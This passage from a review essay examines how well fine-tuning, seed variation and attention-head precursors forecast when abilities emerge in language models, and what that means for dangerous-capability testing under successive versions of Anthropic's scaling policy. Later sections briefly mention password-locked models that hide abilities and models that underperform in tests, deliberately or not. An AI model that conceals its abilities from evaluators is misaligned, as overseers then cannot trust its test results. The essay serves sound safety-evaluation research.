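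The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns each error into a change in the weights, can have a similar effect. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) compared AdamW, the standard optimizer, with a newer one called Muon, in nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs on models of 30 to 600 million parameters. Muon always reached a lower pretraining loss. The fine-tuned models were given a combined score for how well they had learned the new task and how much of their pretraining they had kept. On that score, the 60-million-parameter Muon model did better than the AdamW model after 2.4 billion tokens of pretraining, but worse at every larger amount tested, up to 38.4 billion.

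AdamW overtook Muon sooner in larger models. On a set of mathematical questions and answers, the crossover came at 320 tokens per parameter for the smallest models and at 10 for the largest. Li and colleagues suggest that this depends on how securely a model prefers the right token. They measured the margin by which the right token's score exceeded the average wrong token's score, relative to the spread of the wrong scores. Muon's models had the larger margin after short pretraining and AdamW's after long pretraining, which matches the fine-tuning results.

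OpenLLaMA models with the same loss adapted similarly, but they shared an optimizer and learning-rate schedule as well as a corpus. A forecaster who keeps the corpus but changes the optimizer can't assume the old emergence law still holds.

#### Fifty versions of one model

Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, tested the link between loss and results after fine-tuning on a larger set of training choices. They took a one-billion-parameter model and continued its pretraining on 100 billion tokens in 50 ways. They varied the mixture of text, filtered documents by length, labeled documents by source and used seven training objectives. These objectives included the usual next-token prediction, filling in missing stretches of text (span corruption) and combinations of the two.

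They then fine-tuned every version on three groups of tasks and formed all 1,225 possible pairs of versions. For each pair, they used a measure taken before fine-tuning to predict which version would do better afterwards, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Measure taken before fine-tuning | Commonsense questions | Questions with retrieved text | Questions answered from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
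| Perplexity on next tokens | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on missing stretches of text | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Prompted score on the same group of tasks | 57% | 77% | 47% |
| Prompted score on questions with retrieved text | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Classifier combining five measures | 75% | 73% | 75% |

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so it ranks models exactly as loss does. It did worse than chance in all three groups, where the model with the higher perplexity was the better one after fine-tuning 62% to 67% of the time. Much of this is probably due to the mixture of training objectives. A model trained to fill gaps is at a disadvantage on a next-token test but may still perform well after fine-tuning.

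The classifier learned from some of the 50 models and made its predictions on pairs of the others. Its error rate was about 25%, half of what guessing would give. Zeng and colleagues emphasise that this is less than half the error rate of perplexity, but that comparison makes the classifier look better than it is, because perplexity's error rate of 63% to 69% was worse than guessing. The classifier was right about 90% of the time when the fine-tuned models differed most, and barely better than chance when they were close.

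When two models were compared on questions answered from memory, the one with the higher prompted score was also the better one after fine-tuning slightly less than half the time. Prompting and fine-tuning can therefore rank models differently on the same tasks, even when the models are all the same size.

#### What each direction of prediction can show

Zeng and colleagues predicted fine-tuned results from measurements taken before fine-tuning, the reverse of what the emergence law does. Accurate predictions of this kind help a developer decide which model to fine-tune, but they do not forecast emergence, and neither does using prompts to preview fine-tuning.

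The emergence law would be undermined if loss were unrelated to fine-tuned scores within a single run, because there would be no curve to fit. The 50 versions don't show this, since they differ in objective and data, which the law assumes are fixed, and Zeng and colleagues left intermediate checkpoints for later research. Their result is a strong reason not to apply a law from one way of training to another, but only a weak reason to doubt it within one run.

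### How to measure successful adaptation

These studies also use different measures of how well a model adapts. Sun and Dredze measured the score after fine-tuning and the gain over prompting, Li and colleagues also measured forgetting, and the Pythia experiment measured the compute each checkpoint needed. The choice of measure can change the answer. In the invented example below, a model does no better than guessing on three tasks when prompted, and a researcher fine-tunes it on training sets of three sizes.

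| Task | Prompted | 50 examples | 500 examples | 5,000 examples | Total gain | Smallest set giving half the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 50% | 50% | 60% | 80% | 30 points | 5,000 |
| Four-option questions | 25% | 30% | 55% | 70% | 45 points | 500 |
| Free-form answers | 0% | 30% | 38% | 40% | 40 points | 50 |

The yes-or-no task has the highest final score, the four-option task has the largest gain, and the free-form task needs the fewest examples. A researcher could defend any of the three as the task the model adapts to best.

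The final score is the least useful of the three measures for forecasting, because it depends on how hard the test is and how often guessing succeeds. The gain over prompting is also flawed, because it shrinks once prompting begins to work. On the tasks that OLMo-1B learned in pretraining, fine-tuning the final checkpoint added nothing, though the model could do those tasks well. The number of examples needed is closest to what the emergence law uses, which is how that number falls as checkpoints improve. A single checkpoint's number is still not a forecast, because two tasks that both need 500 examples at that checkpoint may approach their thresholds at different speeds.

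Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, defined a single measure of how efficiently a model learns a task from examples. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30 tasks with training sets of 50 to 5,000 examples and plotted each task's score against the size of the set. They rescaled the scores so that 0 is performance without examples and 1 is human performance, or the best observed score if that was higher. A task's data efficiency is the area under its curve, which is near 1 if a few examples were enough and near 0 if even thousands helped little.

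Performance on some tasks improved sharply with 50 examples, while on others it hardly changed until the training set reached a certain size and then improved quickly. The score without examples was a poor predictor of which pattern a task would follow, since tasks with similar starting scores could need very different numbers of examples to improve.

Je and Raffel also estimated the area from 32 labelled examples without fine-tuning. They picked examples on which the model was least confident and calculated the direction in which each would push the model's weights. If the directions largely agree, the examples reinforce one another and the model should learn quickly. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.675 with data efficiency, and predictions based on it had an error of 8.6%.

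Such an estimate could reduce the compute needed to fit the emergence law by suggesting which training-set sizes are worth trying. But a forecast needs results for one task across many pretrained checkpoints, and Je and Raffel tested one post-trained model on many tasks. They also turn the estimated area into a smooth curve, which would hide the corner that a forecaster wants to locate.

*How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?* (2026), a study of robot control, reports that models with similar designs, and similar success after training on all the available demonstrations, differed several-fold in how efficiently they adapted. The fine-tuning method also mattered. When the researchers froze the part of each model that processes images and language, the recent GR00T models lost at most six percentage points, while the π models lost much more. This is probably because the GR00T models also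 had that part frozen during pretraining, so the rest of the model had already learned to work with fixed inputs.

Another option is to measure how much information a model needs to reach a given score, much as excess description length does. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) does this for two open models before and after post-training. The pretrained versions could reach strong scores on GSM8K, but the score depended heavily on how many bits the added program could use. After post-training, allowing more than about 10,000 bits made almost no difference to the score. Post-training raised the best score somewhat and greatly reduced the information needed to reach it, so comparing only the best scores would have missed most of the change.

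## Chance in when abilities appear, and forecasts made without adaptation

Two training runs with the same text, model size and settings produce different models. Each run starts from random weights and usually reads the text in its own random order, both determined by a number called the seed. The seed hardly affects pretraining loss, but it can determine whether a model gains a particular ability. If one run gains the ability early and an otherwise identical run gains it late or never, a forecast from a single run is less certain than its fitted curve suggests.

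### Two groups of runs

*Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Saphra and Kakade, 2024), a workshop paper, first proposed that many apparent jumps with scale may come from this kind of variation. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) give a fuller account in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that did badly. The share of successful runs and the average accuracy mostly rose gradually as the models got larger, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

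Suppose, for example, that a developer trains ten models at each of four sizes, and every model finishes training with a score of either 0% or 80%.

| Model size | Successful runs | Mean accuracy | Median accuracy | Chance that a series of single runs first succeeds here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 1 of 10 | 8% | 0% | 10% |
| Second | 3 of 10 | 24% | 0% | 27% |
| Third | 6 of 10 | 48% | 80% | 38% |
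| Largest | 9 of 10 | 72% | 80% | 23% |

The mean rises fairly steadily, but no model at the second size scores close to that size's mean of 24%. The median also hides the groups, jumping from 0% to 80% when only three more runs in ten succeed. Developers usually train one model per size, so they would see a sharp threshold, which could fall at any of the four sizes.

Success still requires a minimum scale. In the addition experiment, one-layer models never handled the longer numbers, however wide they were. Successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers, well below the depth at which most runs succeeded. According to the workshop paper, adding layers mainly changed the odds of success, while adding width improved the accuracy of the models that succeeded. Runs still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure, the largest loss on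 any token of the answer.

Training a large language model 80 times would cost too much, so the researchers instead took finished Qwen2.5 models, gave the last attention layer and the output layer new random weights, and trained each model again on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the 80 versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into a group scoring near 0% and a group scoring at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All the 1.5-billion-parameter versions scored around 25% or higher. The loss on MMLU answers also split into groups, but the overall training loss did not.

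The models near 0% failed to give a valid option letter, so this experiment shows the role of chance in learning the answer format more than in learning the subjects. It is also closer to fine-tuning than to pretraining, because the 80 versions shared nearly all their starting weights.

Results don't always become more uniform as models get larger. In another experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. On sentences where the two rules give different results, three-layer models mostly scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned to apply the wrong rule consistently.

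### Sudden gains in the Pythia models

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani et al.) reports similar variation in Pythia, a family of open models trained on ordinary text. The study used ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. In one task, the prompt contains a string and then a copy missing its last token, which the model has to supply. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models learned it earlier on average. In the individual run plotted in the paper, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two checkpoints.

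Each of these results comes from a single prompt. When the researchers tried several copying prompts, only seven of the ten largest models appear to have solved them all, and a model could learn to solve different prompts at different times in a single run. A benchmark score averages over many questions, so it may rise more gradually and vary less between runs than success on any one question.

The sudden gains coincided with changes in the attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model uses to predict the next one. Copying a string requires a head to pick out one or two tokens and ignore the rest, which the paper calls a sparse pattern. For each gain, the researchers imposed the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first successful checkpoint on the checkpoint before it, which recovered most of the improvement. The earlier checkpoint could therefore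 already do most of the task and mainly lacked the right attention patterns. The procedure can't forecast gains because it needs the later checkpoint.

Experiments with artificial data suggest why luck matters. When Baherwani and colleagues pushed the attention heads toward the known correct pattern, the models learned almost immediately. Without that help, lengthening the input could keep the models from making any progress in 10,000 steps on a task they could otherwise learn. Models with more heads did better, and the researchers suspect that each head has an independent chance of finding the pattern. That would explain why larger models are more likely to succeed. But the Pythia models are small and the abilities elementary, so harder abilities may not depend on chance in the same way.

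### What this means for the emergence law

Snell and colleagues fitted the emergence law to one 3-billion-parameter run and checked it against one run at each of the two larger sizes. Their intervals reflect uncertainty in the curve fitted to that run's scores, but not variation between runs. That variation may be one reason two of the four observed thresholds fell outside the intervals, though the published data aren't enough to separate it from other causes.

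On these benchmarks, the thresholds probably varied only modestly by chance. The three OpenLLaMA models started from different random weights, yet they scored similarly at equal loss, as did the 30-odd models that Du and colleagues trained. Large random shifts in the thresholds would have made those scores differ more. But this may not hold for every ability, since the runs in the Qwen experiment had similar training losses and their MMLU scores still split into groups.

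A developer who continues training an existing model wants to know whether that run will succeed. A developer planning a larger model will start from new random weights, so even a perfect method could give only the odds of success at each size. The emergence law gives a single threshold in both cases.

### Whether fine-tuning could pick out the successful runs

Fine-tuning might help with the first case. If language models build abilities gradually, as the networks trained on the parity puzzles did, the runs that need the fewest fine-tuning examples should be the first to gain the ability without fine-tuning.

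Pythia's ten runs per size would allow a direct test. Researchers would choose a size at which about half the runs eventually learn a task, fine-tune an early checkpoint from each run on the same examples, and rank the runs by how few examples they needed. If five of the ten later succeeded, a random ranking would have a 1 in 252 chance of putting those five at the top.

Researchers would have to fine-tune each checkpoint several times, because the results of fine-tuning also vary by chance. The choice of task matters too, because copying might be so easy to teach that every checkpoint would learn it from the same small number of examples, making the ranking uninformative.

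Some abilities may give no usable sign before they appear. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, trained small models on tasks of varying difficulty, with 60 seeds per setting. On the easiest, the time until a model succeeded varied by only about 7% between runs. On the hardest, the waiting times were close to memoryless, as they would be if a run that had already trained for thousands of steps were no closer to success than a new one. If that is what happened, neither fine-tuning nor any other measurement could have predicted when a particular run would gain the ability.

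### Forecasts from easy and hard questions

PassUntil forecasts without adapting the model by extrapolating very low success rates. Wu and Lo developed another such method, based on the opposite trends they had found on easy and hard questions. They measure each question's difficulty by how far the weaker models fall short of full confidence in the correct answer, then divide the questions into three groups of equal size. Using only models below the threshold, they fit one curve to the easy group and another to the hard group. They extend both curves to more training compute and average them. They then convert the result into accuracy using a straight line, also fitted to the weaker models.

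On MMLU, this method predicted the rise in accuracy, while an ordinary S-shaped curve did not. On arithmetic, the S-shaped curve gave a reasonable forecast but missed the acceleration, which this method captured. These comparisons come from graphs, so the size of the errors is hard to judge.

The test also favoured the method. Wu and Lo located the threshold by eye, with the stronger models' scores available, and used every model below it. Their forecast therefore starts just before the rise, and doesn't show how much earlier the method would have worked. The curve for easy questions is a fifth-degree polynomial, which can bend sharply beyond the range of the data. They chose that degree to suit the shape they had already observed. On MMLU, the forecast was too high for the easy questions and too low for the hard ones, so some of its accuracy comes from errors that cancelled out.

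### Forecasts across model families

A forecaster can also use published scores instead of training any models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, combined scores from about 100 public models across many families. They assume that a few underlying capabilities determine a model's performance on most tasks, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn training compute into those capabilities. This lets them put very different models on one scale, which the emergence law can't do.

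They report that several emergent abilities follow a smooth S-shaped curve on this scale and are predictable from small models. They also predicted how well models such as GPT-4 perform as agents from their scores on simpler tests. The second result is useful to someone who already has the model, but it doesn't predict what further training will add.

Wu and Lo object that studies of this kind, including this one, usually fit the curve to some models that are already past the threshold. This makes forecasting much easier, because even one model on the rising part of the curve largely determines the estimate of where the rise begins. Performance on a single task is also harder to forecast than average performance across tasks. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) cites work by Owen in which training compute predicted overall performance on BIG-Bench but not on individual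 tasks.

### Attention heads that form first

Internal precursors come closest to forecasting when an individual run will gain an ability. Howe's 30 small models differed only in their seeds, and they learned induction (repeating what followed a token earlier) between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so chance changed the timing by a factor of about 1.3. Models that earlier formed the precursor, an attention head that attends to the previous token, also learned induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. Early signs of copying in the models' outputs had no relation to the timing (−0.03). A rule based on training loss ranked the runs as well as the attention head did, but it gave a median of 50 steps' notice instead of 975.

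The lead of 975 steps depended on the training settings, and halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. The ratio was steadier, with induction typically appearing at about 1.19 times the step of the warning across 80 runs. A warning at step 5,000 would give a forecast of step 5,950, with an interval from 5,550 to 6,800. Howe tested the interval on five new runs at a different learning rate, and all five fell inside it. With only five runs, the true success rate could still be as low as 55% (at 95% confidence).

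Howe also experimented on networks that memorise their training data long before they generalise, and found that a rule tuned to avoid false alarms gave almost no warning once the training method changed. A developer who changes the training method between models could have the same problem.

Dong used the previous-token head to compare different models instead of different runs. The theory treats an ability as a set of *K* parts that must all be in place, with each part adding to the wait:

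arrival of the ability / arrival of the precursor = *e*^(*β*(*K* − 1))

The constant *β* measures the effect of adding one more part. Induction has two parts, so the formula reduces to one fixed ratio, which Dong estimated as 1.241 from five Pythia models. With this ratio unchanged, forecasts for six other Pythia models, the largest with one billion parameters, had a median error of 5%, and all were within 25%. When 200 randomly chosen heads replaced the true precursor, the error was 42.5%.

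The held-out models were fairly similar to the ones used for fitting. Five of the six were versions trained on text with duplicates removed. Howe also found that five Pythia models all gained induction between the same two checkpoints, at about 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens. Predicting the same point in training for every model might therefore have worked well too, and would be a harder baseline to beat than random heads.

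Dong calls these forecasts a direct counterexample to the claim by Baherwani and colleagues that when an ability appears depends on the random starting weights. The evidence doesn't support Dong's view, because the forecasts compare models of different sizes or with different data, not several runs of the same model. They also cover only induction, which appears early even in small Pythia models, whereas some runs never learn the copying task.

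A precursor doesn't guarantee the next ability, either. In Pythia models with 410 million parameters or more, the ability to learn new labels from examples in the prompt appeared after about five times as many training steps as induction. The 70-million-parameter model gained induction but hadn't gained this ability when its training ended at step 143,000.

Howe's and Dong's papers are both unreviewed preprints with a single author. Dong signs as an independent researcher. Howe gives no affiliation and misnames the emergence-law study's authors, a small but careless mistake in a paper that criticises that study. The two preprints partly support each other. Both report that the previous-token head formed before induction in Pythia and OLMo models, and their ratios of 1.19 and 1.24 are close, although they used different thresholds for when a head counts as formed.

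### How the methods compare

| Method | What it needs | What it forecasts | How far ahead | How its developers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (emergence law) | Checkpoints from one corpus, task examples and dozens of fine-tuning runs | Pretraining loss at which prompted scores start to rise | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute | Four benchmarks already known to emerge |
| Question difficulty (Wu and Lo) | Option probabilities from many models below the threshold | Accuracy at larger amounts of compute | From just below a threshold chosen by eye | Graphs for three multiple-choice tasks |
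| Many model families (Ruan and colleagues) | Published benchmark scores | Scores of stronger models | From small models to larger ones | About 100 public models |
| Precursor across runs (Howe) | A known precursor, frequent checkpoints and earlier runs for calibration | Step at which one run gains induction | About 1.2 times the steps so far | Frozen rules on new two-layer models, including some that could not learn induction |
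| Precursor across models (Dong) | A known precursor and early checkpoints | Step at which a model gains induction | About 1.24 times the steps so far | Frozen ratio on six Pythia models |

Within one run, compute is proportional to the number of steps, so the leads in the first and last two rows are roughly comparable. Fine-tuning signalled an ability at about a quarter to half of the compute the ability eventually needed, while the precursors appeared only about 80% of the way to the ability. But a precursor can predict when the ability will appear in an individual run, and it is easy to measure once identified. Researchers know of such a precursor for induction, but Howe acknowledges that nobody has identified one for most of the abilities that worry developers. Fine-tuning needs only examples of the task, so it is easier to apply to an ability whose mechanism nobody understands.

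## Fine-tuning as an early warning in safety evaluations

AI developers and outside evaluators already fine-tune models when they test for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They usually want to know the most that the current model can do, and only sometimes what the next one will do. One fine-tuning run can help answer both questions. Suppose a model can't plan a cyberattack when prompted but can after fine-tuning on 500 examples. Anyone with the weights and 500 such examples already has a dangerous tool. But the result is weak evidence about what later models will do until researchers repeat the experiment with other checkpoints and smaller training sets.

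How much warning fine-tuning gives depends on what access people who might misuse the model have. If they can only send it prompts, fine-tuning can reveal a dangerous ability before they can use it. If they can fine-tune it themselves, because the developer published the weights or somebody stole them, they may be able to use the ability as soon as fine-tuning can reveal it. The emergence law might help in this case too, since it gives a point of emergence for any number of examples. A developer with 10,000 examples could estimate when 500 will be enough, which is a much shorter extrapolation than to five. But Snell and colleagues tested only forecasts for prompting.

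### Estimating what a model can do now

In 2025, before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible by training it further on biology and cybersecurity tasks. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. OpenAI was estimating how dangerous one model could become. To forecast the abilities of its successor, it would have had to repeat the experiment on a series of models.

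Such an estimate can be too low, because a more skilled team might get more out of the model. Anthropic (2023) acknowledged in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, that nobody can yet determine the true upper limit of what a generative model can do. It also warned that safety training can hide an ability, since a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that can't do it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, advises evaluators to separate real failures from spurious ones, which better prompts, better tools or a little more training would fix. Fine-tuning can remove refusals and, as the password-locked models showed, restore abilities that a model has learned to hide.

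Funders considered both measuring a model's maximum ability and forecasting its later abilities to be unsolved problems. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, which closed in April 2025, offered money for research on predicting the gains from fine-tuning and on predicting how abilities emerge. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, describes current evaluations as closer to snapshots than to guides to future development. Its list of open questions includes one from the UK AI Security Institute, on whether fine-tuning can reliably correct for models that underperform in tests, deliberately or not. Calls for proposals emphasise what is missing, but the funder published this one after the emergence-law study and still considered forecasting an open problem.

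### How Anthropic's testing rules changed

Early versions of Anthropic's policy quantified the warning a developer needs and measured progress in effective compute, which is roughly the compute a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. Anthropic proposed tracking effective compute through measures such as loss on a test set, so it is close to the scale the emergence law uses.

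Version 1.0 required tests for dangerous abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. The company aimed to have the tests give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin. Suppose the danger begins at 6 units and the warning at 1. A model tested just below 1 unit passes, and its next test comes just below 4. That test gives a warning, and effective compute can still grow by a factor of 1.5 before the danger begins, which leaves room for training to continue during the evaluation.

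Version 1.0 also counted what a model could do after a small amount of post-training as part of its present ability. A model fell into the next danger class if it could do a harmful task immediately, or after post-training that cost less than 1% as much as its total training. For the last OpenLLaMA checkpoint in the MMLU experiment, 1% of pretraining is about 10 billion tokens. At 100 tokens per question, that is enough for about 7,000 passes through the full MMLU training set. A pre-emergence model that learned a dangerous task from a few hundred examples would therefore already have been in the higher class, and classifying it would not have required a forecast.

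| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Versions 2.0 and 2.1 (2024–25) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to assess | Every 4 times the effective compute, and every 3 months | After 4 times the effective compute or 6 months of better elicitation | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months, with extra analyses for some more capable models |
| Safety buffer | 6 times the effective compute | No fixed figure | No fixed figure |
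| Allowance for later elicitation | Post-training worth up to 1% of training cost | Headroom for methods a moderately resourced group could use | No fixed figure |
| Forecasts | Internal forecast before each training run | Informal forecast of the next round of tests | Plans for monitoring risks over time |

Version 2.0 dropped the sixfold buffer and the 1% figure. To establish that a test gives a sixfold buffer, a developer has to know how the ability will change over the next sixfold increase. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, because it couldn't predict one with confidence using its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The company considered the risk minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but thought it might need quantitative predictions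 later. The emergence law is an attempt at such a prediction.

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still required fine-tuning, at least to make a model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. It included a safety margin in case someone stole or modified the model in the months after testing, but noted that the effects were very hard to estimate. The forecasts were informal, and Anthropic hoped to improve them enough to rely on them for decisions about risk. If the company couldn't show that a model was far enough below a danger threshold, it would treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold, which gave some protection against poor forecasts.

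Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, rewrote the policy around Risk Reports and published safety goals. Version 3.4 (2026) sets no compute interval for testing and no numerical buffer. It also requires Anthropic to analyse a newly released model if it is significantly more capable than those already assessed, and to analyse some internal models within 30 days of finding that they pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

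### Required and achieved warning

The emergence law's compute leads range from 1.9 to 4.3 times, all short of the sixfold buffer. Only the MMLU lead exceeds the fourfold testing interval. Version 1.0 suggested that more dangerous models might need tests at every doubling, and the CommonsenseQA lead was shorter than even that interval. A forecast could also be off by a factor of two in compute and still count as accurate, and that error could use up half of the longest lead and all of the shortest.

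The comparison leaves out some of a developer's warning time, because a compute lead ends when a model starts to beat guessing, and a model at that point may be far from dangerous. For autonomous replication, version 1.0 set the danger level at 50% success on a set of tasks. The emergence law is unsuited to predicting how long a model would take to get from guessing to 50%.

It is too lenient in another respect, because a developer could reach the next testing point with a model to which the fitted emergence law no longer applies. Effective compute rises when a developer improves its training methods, but the law applies only to models trained in the same way.

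The leads can be converted into time using an illustration in version 3.4, in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a 4.3-fold lead would last about eight months and a 1.9-fold lead about three and a half. Effective compute would triple in six months, the longest gap between Risk Reports. An ability like the one CommonsenseQA measures could therefore go from having no usable forecast to appearing under prompting between two reports.

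### No public case involving a successor

There appears to be no public case in which a developer fine-tuned an older model, recorded a forecast from the result and then checked the forecast against the successor. The tests on OpenLLaMA used larger models whose scores were already known, and the forecast for APPS concerned a model that nobody built. OpenAI made no such forecast in its study of gpt-oss.

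Developers sometimes prepare for a successor model without forecasting its abilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it was finding it harder to rule out that its models could automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, and published the first, for Opus 4.6, in February 2026. Anthropic had judged that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, so the commitment was a precaution against uncertainty and doesn't show that anyone had predicted an ability correctly. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy required it to forecast the results of later tests, and publishing those forecasts beside the results would let outsiders check their accuracy.

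### The costs of false alarms and misses

Under Version 1.0, a warning would pause training unless the stronger safeguards were already in place. If the warning proved false, the company would have to design new tests and revise its policy, with the board's approval, before resuming training. Repeated false alarms could also cause misses later, because the company would replace its tests with less cautious ones after each false alarm.

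A recent delay at Anthropic suggests how far a pause could set a developer back. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Chief executive Dario Amodei called this substantial in an industry where leading American developers are often only a few months apart. He said no safety incident had prompted the delay, so it wasn't a false alarm, but a needless pause of the same length would set a developer back about as far.

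If the company missed a dangerous ability and trained a model past the threshold, version 1.0 required it to lock down the weights immediately and consider deleting them. If it discovered the ability only after release, it would stop serving new customers and look for serious risks among existing ones. Neither response could undo a theft or an attack that had already happened.

The later policy makes a warning less likely to stop training, whether or not the warning is correct. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Version 3.4 commits it to delay only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead, though the company says it would strongly consider pausing in others. Anthropic argues that if one developer stops alone, those with the weakest protections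 set the pace.

A simple rule shows how the two costs affect the decision. If *p* is the chance that the dangerous ability will appear before the next test, *F* the cost of a needless pause and *M* the cost of a miss, pausing is worthwhile when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless pause, the developer should pause at any risk above about 4.8%. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of the dangerous abilities a model lacks will appear before the next test, and that fine-tuning gives a false alarm for half of the others.

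| Share of emerging abilities that fine-tuning detects | Risk after a warning | Risk after no warning |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 17% | 2.2% |
| 60% | 12% | 8.2% |

If the fine-tuning test has a 90% detection rate, the developer should pause after a warning and continue if there is none. At 60%, the risk is above 4.8% with or without a warning, so the developer should pause in both cases. Nobody has measured the detection rate for dangerous abilities.

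### Why failure to adapt is weak reassurance

Even when fine-tuning is done well, its failure to produce an ability can rule that ability out only over a limited range of further training. With the 6,400 examples that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used, a model just below the lowered MMLU threshold would still be guessing after fine-tuning, but a model with about 2.3 times its compute would succeed with prompting alone. If models are tested at every fourfold increase in compute, the ability could therefore appear before the next test.

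With 64,000 examples the threshold fell 23-fold, so a failure after that much fine-tuning would be much more reassuring. But few developers could collect 64,000 worked examples of a serious cyberattack, and creating them would itself be dangerous. We also don't know how far any number of examples would move the threshold for an ability that no model has yet shown.

Fine-tuning may also fail to reveal an ability because it was done poorly. Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. An unsuitable learning rate or damage from overtraining can also hide an ability. A developer could check for these problems by running the same procedure on a similar but harmless task that slightly stronger models can already do when prompted. If fine-tuning worked on that task but failed on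 the dangerous one, poor technique would be less likely to explain the failure.
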